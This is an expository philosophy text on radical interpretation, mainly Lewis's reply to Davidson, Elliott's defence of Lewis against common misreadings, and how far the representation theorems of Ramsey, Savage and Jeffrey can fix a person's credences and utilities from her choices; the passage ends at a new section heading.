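We still don't know what "Ionlay!" means. Suppose it is true when a lion is present. Then, by Truthfulness, Karl should want not to say it unless there is a lion, and should believe that his friend wants the same. When he hears it from someone else, he should come to believe that a lion is present, and he should expect his friend to respond the same way, which is why shouting is worthwhile. He should also believe that his friend expects all this of him, or at least doesn't expect anything to the contrary.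 Karl's attitudes would not fit this pattern if "Ionlay!" meant that lunch was ready.

We can't pair "Ionlay!" with lions as an isolated rule, because the language is generative. We need a finite grammar that also covers "Onay ionlay" (no lion) and "Otway ionslay" (two lions), for the same reason that Davidson needed axioms for words.

Manifestation lets us infer from Karl's readiness to shout "Ionlay!" that he strongly believes whatever the sentence expresses. We could not infer this if he wanted to frighten his friend as a joke, so Manifestation depends slightly on Ao as well. Finally, the Triangle Principle requires the degrees of belief to match, so if "Ionlay!" is true exactly when a lion is present, and Karl has a credence of 0.9 in what it expresses, then he has a credence of 0.9 that a lion is present.

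### Where to begin

Lewis treated Davidson's problem as one part of his own, and compared the orders in which the two of them would solve for the unknowns. He based his version of Davidson's method largely on lectures that Davidson gave in 1970 and 1971. Applied to Karl, it goes like this:

1. Guess at Karl's beliefs and desires by Charity.
2. Set aside the occasions when these would give him a reason to lie, and use his dispositions to speak to work out which sentences he believes.
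3. Assign meanings to the sentences and revise Karl's beliefs at the same time, balancing Charity against the demand for a simple grammar.
4. Choose desires that, together with these beliefs, rationalise everything else he does.
5. If the results change the view of when he might be lying, go back and repeat the process.

Lewis preferred almost the opposite order. He would first use Charity and Rationalisation to work out all of Karl's beliefs and desires, treating Karl's speech as just another kind of bodily movement. Next he would use Truthfulness and Generativity to work out what Karl's sentences mean. Last, he would use the Triangle Principle to express Karl's attitudes in Karl's own language, and Manifestation would then be satisfied automatically.

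Lewis objected to Davidson's order mainly because it made no use of Truthfulness. It also used Karl's non-verbal behaviour to work out his desires but not his beliefs, so his running to the truck would not help to show that he believed there was a lion. Lewis thought that matching beliefs to sentences might be badly indeterminate on its own, even if the whole problem had a fairly determinate solution. For example, Kurt's holding "Es regnet" true on rainy days does not by itself show whether he means rain or snow. An interpreter who followed Lewis would already have evidence of Kurt's beliefs about the weather from his behaviour, such as whether he reached for an umbrella or a sledge.

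The complaint is weaker against Davidson's later unified theory, which derives beliefs and desires together, though only from preferences between sentences. The first step of Lewis's method makes no special use of language, so it could apply to a creature that never spoke.

Lewis did not think the order mattered in the end. A mighty knower could try every complete combination of attitudes and meanings and see which satisfied all six principles.

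### Beliefs as states with typical causes and effects

Lewis thought of beliefs as inner states that cause behaviour. His other writings make this clear, but the 1974 paper is easy to misread as a theory on which Karl's beliefs are only the best summary of his behaviour. In *Reduction of Mind*, Lewis (1994) called the common-sense theory *folk psychology*. We all use it to predict one another, but we cannot state its principles systematically, just as we cannot state most of the grammar we follow.

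Folk psychology associates each mental state with a *causal role*, meaning its typical causes and effects. Damage to the body typically causes pain, and pain typically makes people wince. Lewis proposed to define pain as whichever state typically occupies this role. Philosophers call this kind of theory *functionalism*. Lewis said he did not know whether he was a functionalist, because philosophers disagreed about what the word meant.

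Mental states have other mental states among their causes and effects, so defining them by their causes and effects might seem circular. Karl's belief that a lion is near makes him run only because he also wants to live. Lewis dealt with this by defining the states together, using a technique from Ramsey. We describe how several states affect one another, respond to perception and produce behaviour, leaving a blank in place of each state's name. Each name then refers to whichever state fills its blank when all the blanks are filled at once. Scientists have to discover which states these are. If a certain pattern of neural activity turns out to fill the blank for a belief, then the belief *is* that pattern. In some other creature it might be a pattern of charges on a silicon chip.

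This still leaves the question of why a neural state should be a belief *about a lion*. Elliott (2023), in *Radical Misinterpretation*, explains Lewis's answer with a comparison from Lewis's letters. We assign numbers to temperatures so that relations between the numbers mirror relations between the temperatures, without supposing that a hot stove contains numbers. Similarly, we assign contents to inner states so that the contents reflect what the states do. Davidson had used temperature scales to argue that rival interpretations are equivalent, whereas Lewis used them to explain what it is to assign a content.

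In a simplified model from 1983, Lewis assigned an agent two functions, C for her initial credences and U for her utilities. The pair *fits* if, for any evidence E she might receive, E would put her into a state that causes the act with the highest expected utility, calculated from U and from C conditionalised on E. In the umbrella case, we can give the woman a credence of 0.4 in rain before she looks out only if seeing a dark sky would make her take the umbrella and seeing a clear sky would make her leave it. If we interpret her state before she looks by C, we must also interpret the state that a dark sky puts her into by C conditionalised on a dark sky.

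Lewis knew that more than one pair of beliefs and desires could fit a person's behaviour, so he added limits on which attitudes are intelligible. For example, it makes no sense to attribute to someone a basic desire for a saucer of mud, and some hypotheses are too implausible for anyone to favour before seeing evidence. He also restricted which contents are eligible for beliefs and desires.

The contents Lewis had in mind do not always match our ordinary reports of belief. Pierre has heard of London only under the name "Londres" and thinks it is pretty, so we can truly say that he believes London is pretty. If he were exactly the same inside but the city he had heard of as "Londres" were Bristol, we would have to say that he believes Bristol is pretty. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, wanted the interpretation to assign Pierre the same beliefs in both cases, including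 the belief that the city he has heard of as "Londres" is pretty.

### The untypical Karl

In the same postscripts, Lewis said that he had stated the 1974 problem in an "unduly individualistic way". The interpretation that makes the best sense of Karl considered alone might not include the belief that he is a fool or the desire for fame. He could still have both if he is in the physical states that are this belief and this desire in human beings generally.

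Lewis compared Karl to a pocket calculator, the Texas Instruments 58C. In this model, a certain hardware state is the state of having 6099241494 stored in register 17, because of what that state does in the machine. Suppose one 58C has a factory defect. It can still get into the same hardware state, but the state lacks its normal causes and effects. If we looked only at this machine, we would have no reason to say that the number was stored in it. We say so anyway, because in 58Cs in general, being in that state is having the number stored.

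Interpretation therefore applies to a whole kind of creature. A *scheme* of interpretation assigns attitudes to physical states, and the best scheme is the one that best fits the principles overall, across Karl, other people and some of the ways they might have been. Suppose that Karl is totally paralysed when he sees a lion. He does not run or shout, and is not disposed to do either. But he is in a state that lions typically cause in people, and that typically makes people run, so he believes that a lion is there.

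Lewis admitted that it is odd for Karl's beliefs to depend on what causes what in other people, since they seem to be a matter of how things are with Karl. As a compromise, he proposed that the state itself is entirely inside Karl, and that other people matter only to what makes it the belief that it is. He also thought that exceptions have to be rare, since a state that hardly ever played the role of a belief would not be one. If human brains turned out to differ so much that Karl's kind contained only himself and some of his possible counterparts, the appeal to other people would make little difference.

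The word "typically" creates a technical problem. In *Of Mice and Madmen*, Elliott imagines six mice, each with five neurons of type *a* or *b*. One mouse has five *a*-type neurons, the next has four, and so on down to none. Mice with mostly *a*-type neurons behave in one way and the others behave in another. The mice can be in either of two mental states, each of which typically causes one of these kinds of behaviour. The obvious scheme identifies the first state with having at least three *a*-type neurons. But suppose we identify it instead with having either at least four or none. The mouse with none then replaces the mouse with three, so each group of three has one member that behaves differently from the other two. If "typically" allows one exception per group, the new scheme fits as well as the old one. By making other swaps, we can put any mouse into either mental state.

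The same trick works more easily with human beings, because moving one person into or out of a group of billions has almost no effect on what is typical of the group. Elliott argues that, on Lewis's theory as it stands, this would make it indeterminate what anyone believes. He does not conclude that we should give up functionalism. We could instead prefer schemes with fewer exceptions, or schemes that use more natural physical states. Elliott favours naturalness, though he thinks it also has difficulties. Unnaturalness does seem to be what is wrong with the scheme for the mice, since "at least four or none" is an odd way to group brains. This problem differs from that of the woman who expects rain and the woman who dreads it, where two sets of attitudes fit the same role. Here, different physical states are candidates for the same attitude.

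### Readings of Lewis that Elliott rejects

Many philosophers know Lewis's theory mainly through the 1974 paper. Elliott argues that this has misled both critics and sympathisers, and describes several of the resulting misreadings as myths. Lewis wrote the paper as a conversation with Davidson, and later said he had granted too much common ground.

On one reading of Lewis, Karl's beliefs and desires are those that would make him as rational as possible. Elliott finds this reading in Williams and Lara Buchak, among others, and says it is crucial to arguments against Lewis by Anandi Hattiangadi and by Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek. It is also the main target of Ray Buchanan and Sinan Dogramaci. Elliott argues against this reading by citing Lewis's 1994 statement that folk psychology can be "a theory of imperfect, near-enough rationality". Even in 1974, Lewis asked only that Karl's attitudes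 be "coherent enough" for us to compare expected utilities.

The difference matters when Karl does something silly. Suppose he locks his door, sees that it is locked, and goes back twice to check. An interpreter who maximised his rationality would look for a belief or desire that made the checking sensible, such as a belief that locks often spring open. Lewis can say that Karl knows the door is locked and checks it anyway. The misreading is still understandable, because although Lewis nearly always warned that decision theory is too idealised to describe real people, Elliott notes that he left the warning out twice, and one of those places was the passage on decision theory in the 1974 paper.

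On another reading, Lewis held that having certain beliefs just is behaving in certain patterns in response to evidence. Elliott calls this reading the myth of *interpretivism* and attributes it to Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore, Eriksson and Hájek, and Hattiangadi, among others. The textual evidence against this reading is strong. In 1994 Lewis described an analysis of this kind, classified it as behaviourist, and agreed with an imagined opponent who insisted that beliefs are inner causes of behaviour. In a letter of 1991 he called his own 1974 paper "too behaviouristic". He also could not have held the view because the paralysed Karl has beliefs but no relevant behaviour.

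Lewis may still have accepted interpretationism in some sense. In the postscripts, he wrote that to believe one is a fool is to be someone to whom the best scheme for one's kind assigns that belief. This is very close to saying that people have their beliefs because the correct interpretation assigns them, as long as we interpret the kind and not the individual. Elliott accepts that the label might apply if it means only that standards of rationality help to define the attitudes, but he thinks "functionalism" describes that view better. With his correction, Elliott answers critics who look at Karl in isolation, but not those who doubt that a best interpretation could settle what people believe at all.

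Hattiangadi also compares Lewis's principles to voters. Ms Charity ranks interpretations by how well they fit Karl's evidence, Ms Rationalisation ranks them by how well they fit his behaviour, and the correct interpretation is the best compromise. Elliott objects that neither ranking takes into account how Karl would have behaved if his evidence had been different. Karl might be afraid of clowns without ever meeting one, and part of having this fear is that he would run if he did. Lewis's 1983 model takes such facts into account. In 1974 he had included counterfactual facts in P, but his statement of Rationalisation mentions only what Karl actually does, so Hattiangadi's reading of that paper is not unreasonable.

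*Source intentionality* raises a harder question. Several philosophers, including Adam Pautz, have thought that Lewis must first settle what Karl sees and which options he is choosing between, and only then apply Charity and Rationalisation. If so, Lewis still owes us an account of how physical facts determine the content of perception and choice. Hattiangadi and Orri Stefánsson add that what people see can depend on what they expect, which would make the account circular. (Elliott also rejects their claim that Lewis relied on representation theorems to get from preferences to beliefs and desires.)

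Elliott replies that Lewis determined the content of perception, belief, desire and intention together, with only the physical inputs and outputs fixed beforehand. In Lewis's example, a state that round things typically cause is a good candidate for being the experience of something round. But that experience also has typical effects, such as the belief that something round is there. A state that had the right causes but never led to that belief or to suitable behaviour would be a worse candidate.

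The same approach helps with what Williams calls an *option-fatalist*, an agent who is always certain that she can do only what she in fact does. Every act is then trivially the best of her options, so Rationalisation alone can never exclude this interpretation of anyone. Elliott excludes it by asking how a reasonable person with normal experiences could have come to believe this. Williams cannot use this reply, because he has to fix people's options before he assigns them any beliefs.

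This is a good defence of what Lewis intended, but it makes his task harder in one respect. Williams can assume that Karl sees a cube to his left, and every rival interpretation must respect this. On Lewis's approach, a rival may also change what Karl sees and what he is trying to do, as long as the interpretation fits as a whole. Elliott acknowledges that neither Lewis nor anyone else has given a complete account of how physical facts fix the content of experience.

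### If two interpretations tie

At the end of the 1974 paper, Lewis considered how much indeterminacy to expect. He conceded to Quine that the truth conditions of whole sentences do not settle the meanings of the words in them. He also expected that some people would not fit the principles perfectly under any interpretation. For instance, a compulsive thief has confused desires, and several interpretations may be equally good compromises between making sense of his thefts and of the rest of his life.

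David Lewis refused to accept that two interpretations could satisfy every constraint perfectly and still disagree about beliefs, desires or the truth conditions of sentences. He had seen no convincing example, and he found the idea far less credible than the hypothesis that philosophers had misconceived the whole problem. His "Credo" was that if someone proved that the constraints found so far allowed two such interpretations, he would conclude that some constraint was still missing.

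This is reasonable if folk psychology resembles grammar, although it may look like a refusal to let anything count against the theory. When linguists' rules for English permit a sentence that every speaker rejects, the linguists conclude that they have left out a rule. In the same way, if Lewis's six principles permit an interpretation that everybody would find absurd, we must be using some further principle to reject it. The argument is weaker when the principles permit two interpretations and neither is absurd.

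The choices of the woman with the umbrella fit both the interpretation on which she starts with a credence of 0.4 in rain and the one on which she starts with a credence of 0.1 and a dread of rain. We can use charity to decide between them if she has plenty of evidence. If she knows that it has rained on forty of the last hundred mornings like this one, any sensible inductive method will give her a credence of around 0.4. But if she has just arrived in a country whose climate she knows nothing about, both credences might be reasonable. Plenty of people also hate being caught in the rain. There may be no further common-sense principle for choosing between the interpretations.

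In the postscripts, Lewis gave a less defiant answer. If several schemes tie for best, Karl's attitudes are indeterminate wherever the schemes disagree. We could then attribute to him only the attitudes on which all the best schemes agree. Lewis also mentioned the more daring option of attributing to Karl every attitude that any of the best schemes assigns. On this second option, we would say that the woman in the unfamiliar country, under the dark sky, both thinks rain more likely than not and thinks it unlikely.

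By then, Lewis had found his own argument that very different interpretations could fit the causal roles equally well. This argument underlies the case of Karl at the seesaw. As his Credo required, he looked for the missing constraint, and so he restricted which contents are eligible.

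## Reading beliefs and desires off choices

Lewis's Credo was that if two very different interpretations both fit a person perfectly, we have overlooked some constraint. Decision theorists seem to have proved that we need no further constraint to interpret people whose preferences are orderly enough. Suppose an interpreter knows every choice a gambler would make between any two bets. The bets can pay out in anything the gambler cares about, and she understands their terms. A *representation theorem* establishes that, if her preferences meet certain conditions, they match those of someone who maximises expected utility with some combination of credences and utilities. The best-known theorems also establish that only one combination fits her preferences, apart from the choice of unit and zero point for utility.

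### Ramsey's coin

A gambler who bets on a horse called Juniper to win a bicycle may be confident in Juniper, or she may think the horse has little chance but badly want a bicycle. In "Truth and Probability", published in 1931, the year after his death, Ramsey found a way to tell these possibilities apart. He assumed that people maximise expected utility, and looked for a pair of bets that would reveal the gambler's credence before the interpreter knew how much she wanted the prizes.

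The interpreter first needs an *ethically neutral* proposition, which is one whose truth or falsity makes no difference in itself to how much she values anything. Suppose a coin is lying under a cup and she does not care which side is up. He offers her two bets:

- a bicycle if the coin is heads, and a radio if it is tails
- a radio if the coin is heads, and a bicycle if it is tails

She would rather have the bicycle than the radio, but she doesn't mind which bet she gets. If h is her credence in heads, and B and R are the utilities of the bicycle and the radio, then

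hB + (1 − h)R = hR + (1 − h)B

This rearranges to (2h − 1)(B − R) = 0. Since B and R are different, h must be 1/2.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* set out this derivation and show where it relies on neutrality. Strictly, there are four utilities, because a bicycle with the coin heads up might be worth more to her than a bicycle with the coin tails up. Suppose instead that the bets were on whether her football team will win, and the prizes were a large team flag and a small one. If a win would double the difference in value between the flags, she would be indifferent between the swapped bets when her credence in a win was 1/3, because 1/3 × 2 = 2/3 × 1. An interpreter who assumed neutrality would wrongly conclude that her credence was 1/2.

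He can use the coin to build a scale of utility. He picks two outcomes and numbers them as he likes, say 100 for a holiday and 0 for nothing. Then he looks for a prize that she values exactly as much as a bet that gives her the holiday on heads and nothing on tails. If that prize is the bicycle, its utility is 50. If she values the radio exactly as much as a coin bet between the bicycle and nothing, its utility is 25. He can also compare gaps in utility. If she is indifferent between "A if heads, D if tails" and "B if heads, C if tails", the gap between A and B must equal the gap between C and D.

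Now he can measure her credence in anything else. Suppose she values the radio as much as a bet that pays the holiday if Juniper wins and nothing otherwise. If c is her credence that Juniper will win, then 100c + 0(1 − c) = 25, so c is 0.25. In general, if she is indifferent between getting B for certain and a bet that pays A if a proposition is true and C if it is false, her credence in the proposition is (B − C) / (A − C). In *Ramsey's representation theorem*, Bradley (2004) takes the view that in many ways nobody has surpassed this solution to the problem of measuring partial belief.

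The calculation about Juniper assumes that the holiday is worth 100 to her whether or not Juniper wins. But if she owns the horse, she might enjoy the holiday more after a win. Ramsey can allow for this because his outcomes are complete worlds, so a holiday after a win and a holiday after a defeat can have different utilities. To measure these utilities, however, he would have to offer her a bet in which Juniper wins if the coin lands heads, and no bookmaker can make a race depend on a coin.

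The calculation also assumes that her credence that Juniper will not win is 1 − c. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Ramsey's definition of credence presupposes this, so he does not infer it from her choices.

### Savage's acts

Leonard Savage, in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), did without ethically neutral propositions. He described a decision using *states*, which are ways the world might be that the agent doesn't control, and *consequences*, which specify everything she cares about. An *act* is a rule that gives a consequence for each state. Taking an umbrella, for example, might give "dry but burdened" in both rain and dry weather. Savage's main assumptions about the gambler's preferences are roughly these:

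- She can compare any two acts, and if she likes one at least as much as a second, and the second at least as much as a third, she likes the first at least as much as the third.
- If two acts have the same consequences in the rain, her preference between them depends only on what they give her in dry weather.
- If she prefers £20 to £10, she prefers it in every state that she takes seriously.
- If she would rather stake a bicycle on rain than on dry weather, she would also rather stake a holiday on rain.
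- She can divide the states as finely as necessary, for example by adding the results of a long series of coin tosses.
- She has preferences between all possible acts, including every rule that assigns consequences to states.

The interpreter can then measure her credence in rain by comparing bets with the same prize. Suppose a bag contains a hundred numbered balls, and she doesn't mind which number she bets on. If she is indifferent between a bet that pays £100 if it rains and one that pays £100 if someone draws a ball numbered 1 to 40, her credence in rain is 0.4. Savage proved that if her preferences meet all his conditions, exactly one set of credences represents them, together with utilities that are fixed except for their unit and zero point.

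The last assumption on the list has attracted the most criticism. It requires *constant acts*, which have the same consequence in every state. If one possible consequence is getting soaked in a downpour, there must be an act that would get the agent soaked in a downpour even in dry weather. Elliott (2021), in *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation*, argues that how serious this problem is depends on how finely she distinguishes between consequences. If she cared only about being wet or dry, a bucket of water and a roof might be enough to produce either consequence in any weather. But most people care about many things, so some of the acts that Savage needs will be impossible.

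### When a prize is worth more in the rain

Savage's theorem establishes that only one set of credences fits if the utility of a consequence is the same in every state. Without this restriction, other credences fit just as well, as they did for the woman who doubted rain but dreaded it. Here are two interpretations of the gambler as she decides whether to take an umbrella:

| | Thinks rain as likely as not | Thinks rain unlikely |
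|---|---|---|
| Credence: rain / dry | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.2 / 0.8 |
| Utility with an umbrella: rain / dry | 4 / 6 | 10 / 3.75 |
| Utility without one: rain / dry | 0 / 8 | 0 / 5 |
| Expected utility of taking it | 5 | 5 |
| Expected utility of leaving it | 4 | 4 |

To get from the interpretation on which rain is as likely as not to the one on which it is unlikely, we multiply her credence in rain by 0.4 and divide every utility in the rain by 0.4. We also multiply her credence in dry weather by 1.6 and divide every utility there by 1.6. Now take any act whatever, and call its original utilities x in the rain and y in dry weather. Its new expected utility is

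(0.2 × x/0.4) + (0.8 × y/1.6) = 0.5x + 0.5y

This was its expected utility before the change, so the two interpretations agree about every act, including acts that nobody has thought of yet.

The same proof works for any number of states. For each state s, let P(s) be her credence in it and U(a, s) the utility of act a there. Choose a positive number k(s) for each state, so that the products P(s)k(s) sum to 1. The new credences are P(s)k(s) and the new utilities are U(a, s)/k(s). When we multiply them, k(s) cancels out in every state, so every act keeps its expected utility. Since we can choose the factors freely within that constraint, we can give her any credence in rain between 0 and 1. It could be one in a million, as long as we make her care enough about what happens in the rain.

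This affects what an interpreter can conclude from Savage's proof, though it doesn't contradict the proof. When the gambler doesn't mind whether she stakes £100 on rain or on dry weather, Savage's method gives rain a credence of 0.5. On the rival interpretation, she thinks dry weather is four times as likely as rain, but a pound is worth four times as much to her in the rain. She still prefers £20 to £10 in both kinds of weather, so she meets Savage's condition that her preferences between consequences be the same in every state. That condition concerns only the order of her preferences, and the rival interpretation changes how much more she values £20 than £10 in each kind of weather. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, note that the standard theorems cannot correctly represent people whose utilities depend on the state, and that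 ours arguably do.

We could tell the two interpretations apart if we knew whether the gambler would rather have an umbrella in dry weather or in rain. If she thinks rain is as likely as not, she would prefer dry weather, which has a utility of 6, to rain, which has a utility of 4. If she thinks rain is unlikely, she would prefer rain, with a utility of 10, to dry weather, with a utility of 3.75. But we cannot learn her preference by offering her an umbrella, because she can choose whether to carry it but not whether it rains.

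### Preferring one piece of news to another

Richard Jeffrey's theory, which Davidson adapted to sentences, includes comparisons like this. We can think of a preference between propositions as a preference for one piece of news over another. The gambler might rather learn that it will be dry and she will have her umbrella than that it will rain and she will have it. The utility of a proposition for her is the average utility of the ways it might be true, weighted by how likely she thinks each is if the proposition is true.

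Ethan Bolker proved a representation theorem for this theory in 1966. If her preferences satisfy the axioms, they determine her credences p and utilities u up to a *fractional linear transformation*. This means that we can replace them with

p\*(X) = p(X)(c·u(X) + d)

u\*(X) = (a·u(X) + b) / (c·u(X) + d)

Here a, b, c and d are numbers with ad − bc greater than 0. The quantity c·u(X) + d must be positive for every proposition X she gives any credence, and it must equal 1 for a proposition that is bound to be true. If c is 0, only the scale of utility changes. Otherwise, her credences can change too.

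Suppose the gambler has already bet on Juniper. If Juniper wins she collects, if Juniper loses she loses her stake, and if the organisers abandon the race she gets her stake back. We can set the utility of a certain truth to 0 on both scales, which makes b equal to 0 and d equal to 1. With a = 1.2 and c = 0.2, we get these two interpretations:

| | Juniper wins | Race abandoned | Juniper loses |
|---|---|---|---|
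| Original credence | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Original utility | 5 | 0 | −2 |
| New credence | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| New utility | 3 | 0 | −4 |

On the original interpretation, she thinks the organisers are more likely to abandon the race than Juniper is to win it, and on the new one she thinks the opposite. Yet her ranking of the possible news is the same on both. "Juniper doesn't lose" has a utility of 2 on the original interpretation and about 1.7 on the new one, so it ranks between a win and an abandoned race on both. "Juniper doesn't win" has a utility of −1.25 on the original interpretation and −2 on the new one, so it ranks between an abandoned race and a defeat on both.

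This works because each new product of credence and utility is 1.2 times the old one. The new credences still add up to 1, so we can calculate the utility of any combination of outcomes in the usual way. The formula also keeps the utilities in the same order.

The only general solution within Jeffrey's theory is to suppose that her utilities have no upper or lower limit, since any value of c other than 0 would then make some credence negative. *Radical interpretation and decision theory* (*Synthese*, 2021) mentions unbounded preferences as a possible solution but calls them psychologically questionable. An interpretationist would also have to say that only people with such extreme desires have determinate beliefs, which is hard to accept.

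### Different degrees of belief and a different rule

So far, every interpretation has given the gambler credences that obey the laws of probability and made her maximise expected utility. Zynda, in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief* (2000), observed that the same preferences also fit an interpretation that drops both assumptions. In his example, we multiply each of her original credences by 9 and add 1, so that her degrees of belief run from 1 to 10. If her credences in rain and in dry weather were both 0.5, her degrees of belief in them are now both 5.5. These add up to 11, but her degree of belief that it will either rain or stay dry is 10, so her degrees of belief don't add up as probabilities do.

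She also follows a new rule. For each act, she multiplies her degree of belief in each state by the utility of the act in that state, adds up the results, and then subtracts the sum of the utilities. With the original utilities from the umbrella case, this gives:

- Take it: (5.5 × 4) + (5.5 × 6) − (4 + 6) = 45
- Leave it: (5.5 × 0) + (5.5 × 8) − (0 + 8) = 36

These figures are nine times the expected utilities of 5 and 4. The figure for any other act is also nine times its expected utility, because the subtraction cancels the 1 that we added to each credence. Therefore we cannot infer from her preferences alone that she has probabilistic credences.

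The new numbers might describe the same beliefs on a different scale, as Fahrenheit and centigrade do for temperature. In a later draft, *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, Elliott looks for a test of whether two representations are notational variants or describe different psychologies. Someone who thinks Zynda's numbers are only new notation can still say that the gambler thinks rain exactly as likely as dry weather. But they need to explain which features of the standard numbers describe her mind and which belong to the notation, and a representation theorem does not provide that explanation.

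Zynda allowed that a defender of the standard view could add other considerations, such as simplicity. This is a good reply to his own example, since the standard rule fits the same choices without the extra subtraction. It is less convincing against an interpretation on which utility depends on the weather, because many people do value things differently in different weather, even though it would be simpler if they didn't. Simplicity doesn't help us choose between the two interpretations of the gambler who bet on Juniper, because both use the same rule, and credences of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 are no simpler than 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3.

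One could also defend the standard representation as useful. An economist who only wants to predict what the gambler will buy can use whichever numbers are convenient. Interpretationists cannot choose numbers for convenience, because they want to know what she believes. Ramsey himself seems to have become less interested in psychology. His *Probability and Partial Belief* (1929) replaced the psychological reading of his earlier theory with one on which the laws of probability are a condition of consistency. On that reading, it is no objection that a real person's mind might work differently.

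Meacham and Weisberg object more generally that being representable as having certain credences is not the same as having them. We can represent a bank machine as a tireless human teller, but it isn't one. They imagine that Sherlock Holmes maximises expected utility until a blow to the head gives him the credences and utilities of his enemy Moriarty, while his preferences stay the same. He now wants Irene Adler to be in danger and believes that one plan would endanger her, but he still prefers the plan that will keep her safe. A representation theorem would still assign him his old beliefs and desires.

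Someone who thinks that a person's beliefs *are* whichever ones best represent her preferences must deny that this could happen. Meacham and Weisberg point out that this denial is a further assumption and not part of any theorem. They also think it fits poorly with ordinary psychology, because beliefs are closely connected with anger, fear and perception as well as with preference. Plenty of people know that cockroaches are harmless but would still leave the room sooner than brush one off the desk.

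Lewis could accept the story about Holmes. Like the paralysed Karl, Holmes would have beliefs and desires that lacked their typical effects in him.

### Changing the evidence or changing the options

Lewis must have known the theorems of Ramsey and Savage, but he still held that a person's evidence and choices leave her beliefs and desires radically open. Elliott gives a numerical version of Lewis's argument. Suppose that three worlds match in everything the gambler will ever perceive or do, and differ only in whether a distant planet has one, two or three moons. Here are two interpretations of her attitudes to these worlds:

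| | One moon | Two moons | Three moons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original credence | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Original utility | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Rival credence | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Rival utility | 7 | 7 | 5 |

On both interpretations, the three worlds have a total credence of 0.6 and an average utility of 7. Nothing she does or learns distinguishes these worlds, so only the total and the average affect her choices. She would make the same choices on any evidence whether she was fairly sure that there are three moons or certain that there are not. Interpretations with bubble worlds use the same freedom to assign credence and utility, on a much larger scale.

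Savage's interpreter cannot solve the problem by offering her bets on the number of moons. If such a bet ever paid out, the number of moons would affect what she perceived, contrary to what we supposed.

Elliott thinks that Lewis and the theorems don't conflict because they are about different kinds of choices. In Lewis's theory, the interpreter knows what the gambler would do if her *evidence* were different, whereas the theorems are usually applied to what she would choose if her *options* were different. Suppose she goes out for Thai food, which she prefers to everything else she could do that evening, including dancing like a chicken and singing a Springsteen ballad. To find out how she ranks those two, the interpreter needs to know which she would choose if they were her only options.

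Changing her evidence will not give the interpreter this information. She would have to learn that she was going to dance or sing, and learn nothing else that might affect her preference between them. But her evidence consists of particular sights, sounds and smells, and she could not learn exactly that from any sequence of them. Giving her more options would not help either. If she could make any proposition true, she would always bring about the best world that her evidence left open, and he would learn little about how she ranked everything else.

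Elliott also raises some better-known obstacles. The interpreter cannot tell from the agent's behaviour alone what she thought her options were, because that depends on her beliefs. If she chooses Thai food, she may prefer it to Italian or may like them equally. The interpreter also sees her choose from different sets of options at different times, so he cannot tell from those choices how an option on Monday compares with one on Tuesday.

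One could add facts about what she would choose from other sets of options. Elliott replies that these choices would not reveal her actual preferences. If dancing and singing became the only things she could do, but she still believed she could have Thai food, she would set off for the restaurant. She would choose between dancing and singing only if she knew she had no other options. To become convinced of this, she would have to revise a great many beliefs about how the world works, so her choice would reveal the preferences of somebody with very different beliefs.

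Elliott accepts that the method works reasonably well for minor changes. If someone goes to the Italian restaurant because the Thai one is closed, we can conclude that she already preferred it to the remaining restaurants. Being offered a choice between two bets doesn't overturn her view of the world either, so betting can still provide good evidence about her credences. But the theorems require her to rank a vast range of options, and many of these comparisons would involve bizarre circumstances.

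A defender of Lewis could try to distinguish the interpretations of the moons by treating belief and desire as separate physical states. Someone else might then share the gambler's beliefs but not her desires. The average utility of the three worlds is 6 if we combine the original credences with the rival utilities, and 4.5 if we combine the rival credences with the original utilities. Neither figure is 7, so the two interpretations might lead to different predictions about people who shared only one of her states.

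Elliott finds that this reply excludes some rivals but not others. Suppose we reverse the original numbers, so that one, two and three moons have credences of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and utilities of 9, 6 and 3. The average is still 7. Any utilities that someone might combine with the original credences can be reversed to give the same result with the reversed credences.

### From the physical facts to beliefs

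*Radical interpretation and decision theory* criticises an argument for physicalism about content, the view that the physical facts necessitate the facts about what people believe, desire and mean. On this argument, an ideal interpreter who knew all the physical facts about a person could work out her preferences from her behaviour, then use a representation theorem to deduce her credences and utilities. For this to work, the interpreter must start only from facts he can state in physical terms, and he must be able to rule out every incorrect interpretation. The paper argues that no existing theorem meets both requirements for ordinary people.

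Jeffrey's conditions are fairly modest, but they allow too many interpretations. In the paper's example, a woman considers two propositions. One is that it will snow in London in December and she will have a successful career. The other is the same, but with snow in Copenhagen instead of London. The paper claims that her preferences cannot determine which she thinks is more likely.

The formula for Jeffrey's theory does not support this example. When we change the interpretation, we multiply the credence in each proposition by a number that depends only on the proposition's utility. If the woman doesn't care where it snows, and snow gives her no evidence about anything she does care about, the two propositions have the same utility. We then multiply both credences by the same number, so the higher one stays higher. The objection works for propositions whose utilities are far enough apart,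 such as Juniper's winning and the organisers' abandoning the race.

Savage's theorem gives unique credences, but only for people who have preferences between impossible acts. In 2018, Haim Gaifman and Yang Liu weakened his assumption to require only two constant acts with different values. The *Synthese* paper replies that this is still too demanding. If the woman thinks a meteorite might wipe out humanity, the weaker assumption still requires her to have preferences about an act that would have the same consequence whether the meteorite struck or humanity survived for another 200,000 years. It would be strange if she needed such preferences to have beliefs.

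James Joyce supplements Jeffrey's theory with facts about which propositions the agent believes more strongly than others. This gives unique credences, but the interpreter was supposed to discover facts of that kind. Richard Bradley adds preferences between conditionals, such as preferring to learn that if there is chicken for dinner there will be white wine than to learn that if there is beef there will be beer. A host could let the woman choose between chicken with white wine and beef with beer, but it seems that no choice would reveal her preference between the conditionals themselves.

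The paper concludes that this argument has little prospect of success, but not that physicalism about content is false. Elliott agrees that the theorems cannot be used to derive beliefs from behaviour, but denies that Lewis needed them for that. Lewis also had the principle of Charity, which can favour one credence over another if the gambler has studied Juniper's record.

The paper answers that an interpreter cannot apply Charity to the gambler unless he already knows what evidence she has received and what she believed before she received it. This is a serious problem for anyone who settles preferences first and applies Charity afterwards. Lewis meant to determine perception, belief and desire together, so he can test an account of both what she saw in the racing pages and what she concluded from it. That avoids the circularity, but it means giving up on deducing her beliefs from her bets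 alone.

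## Actions that would succeed only in some possible worlds

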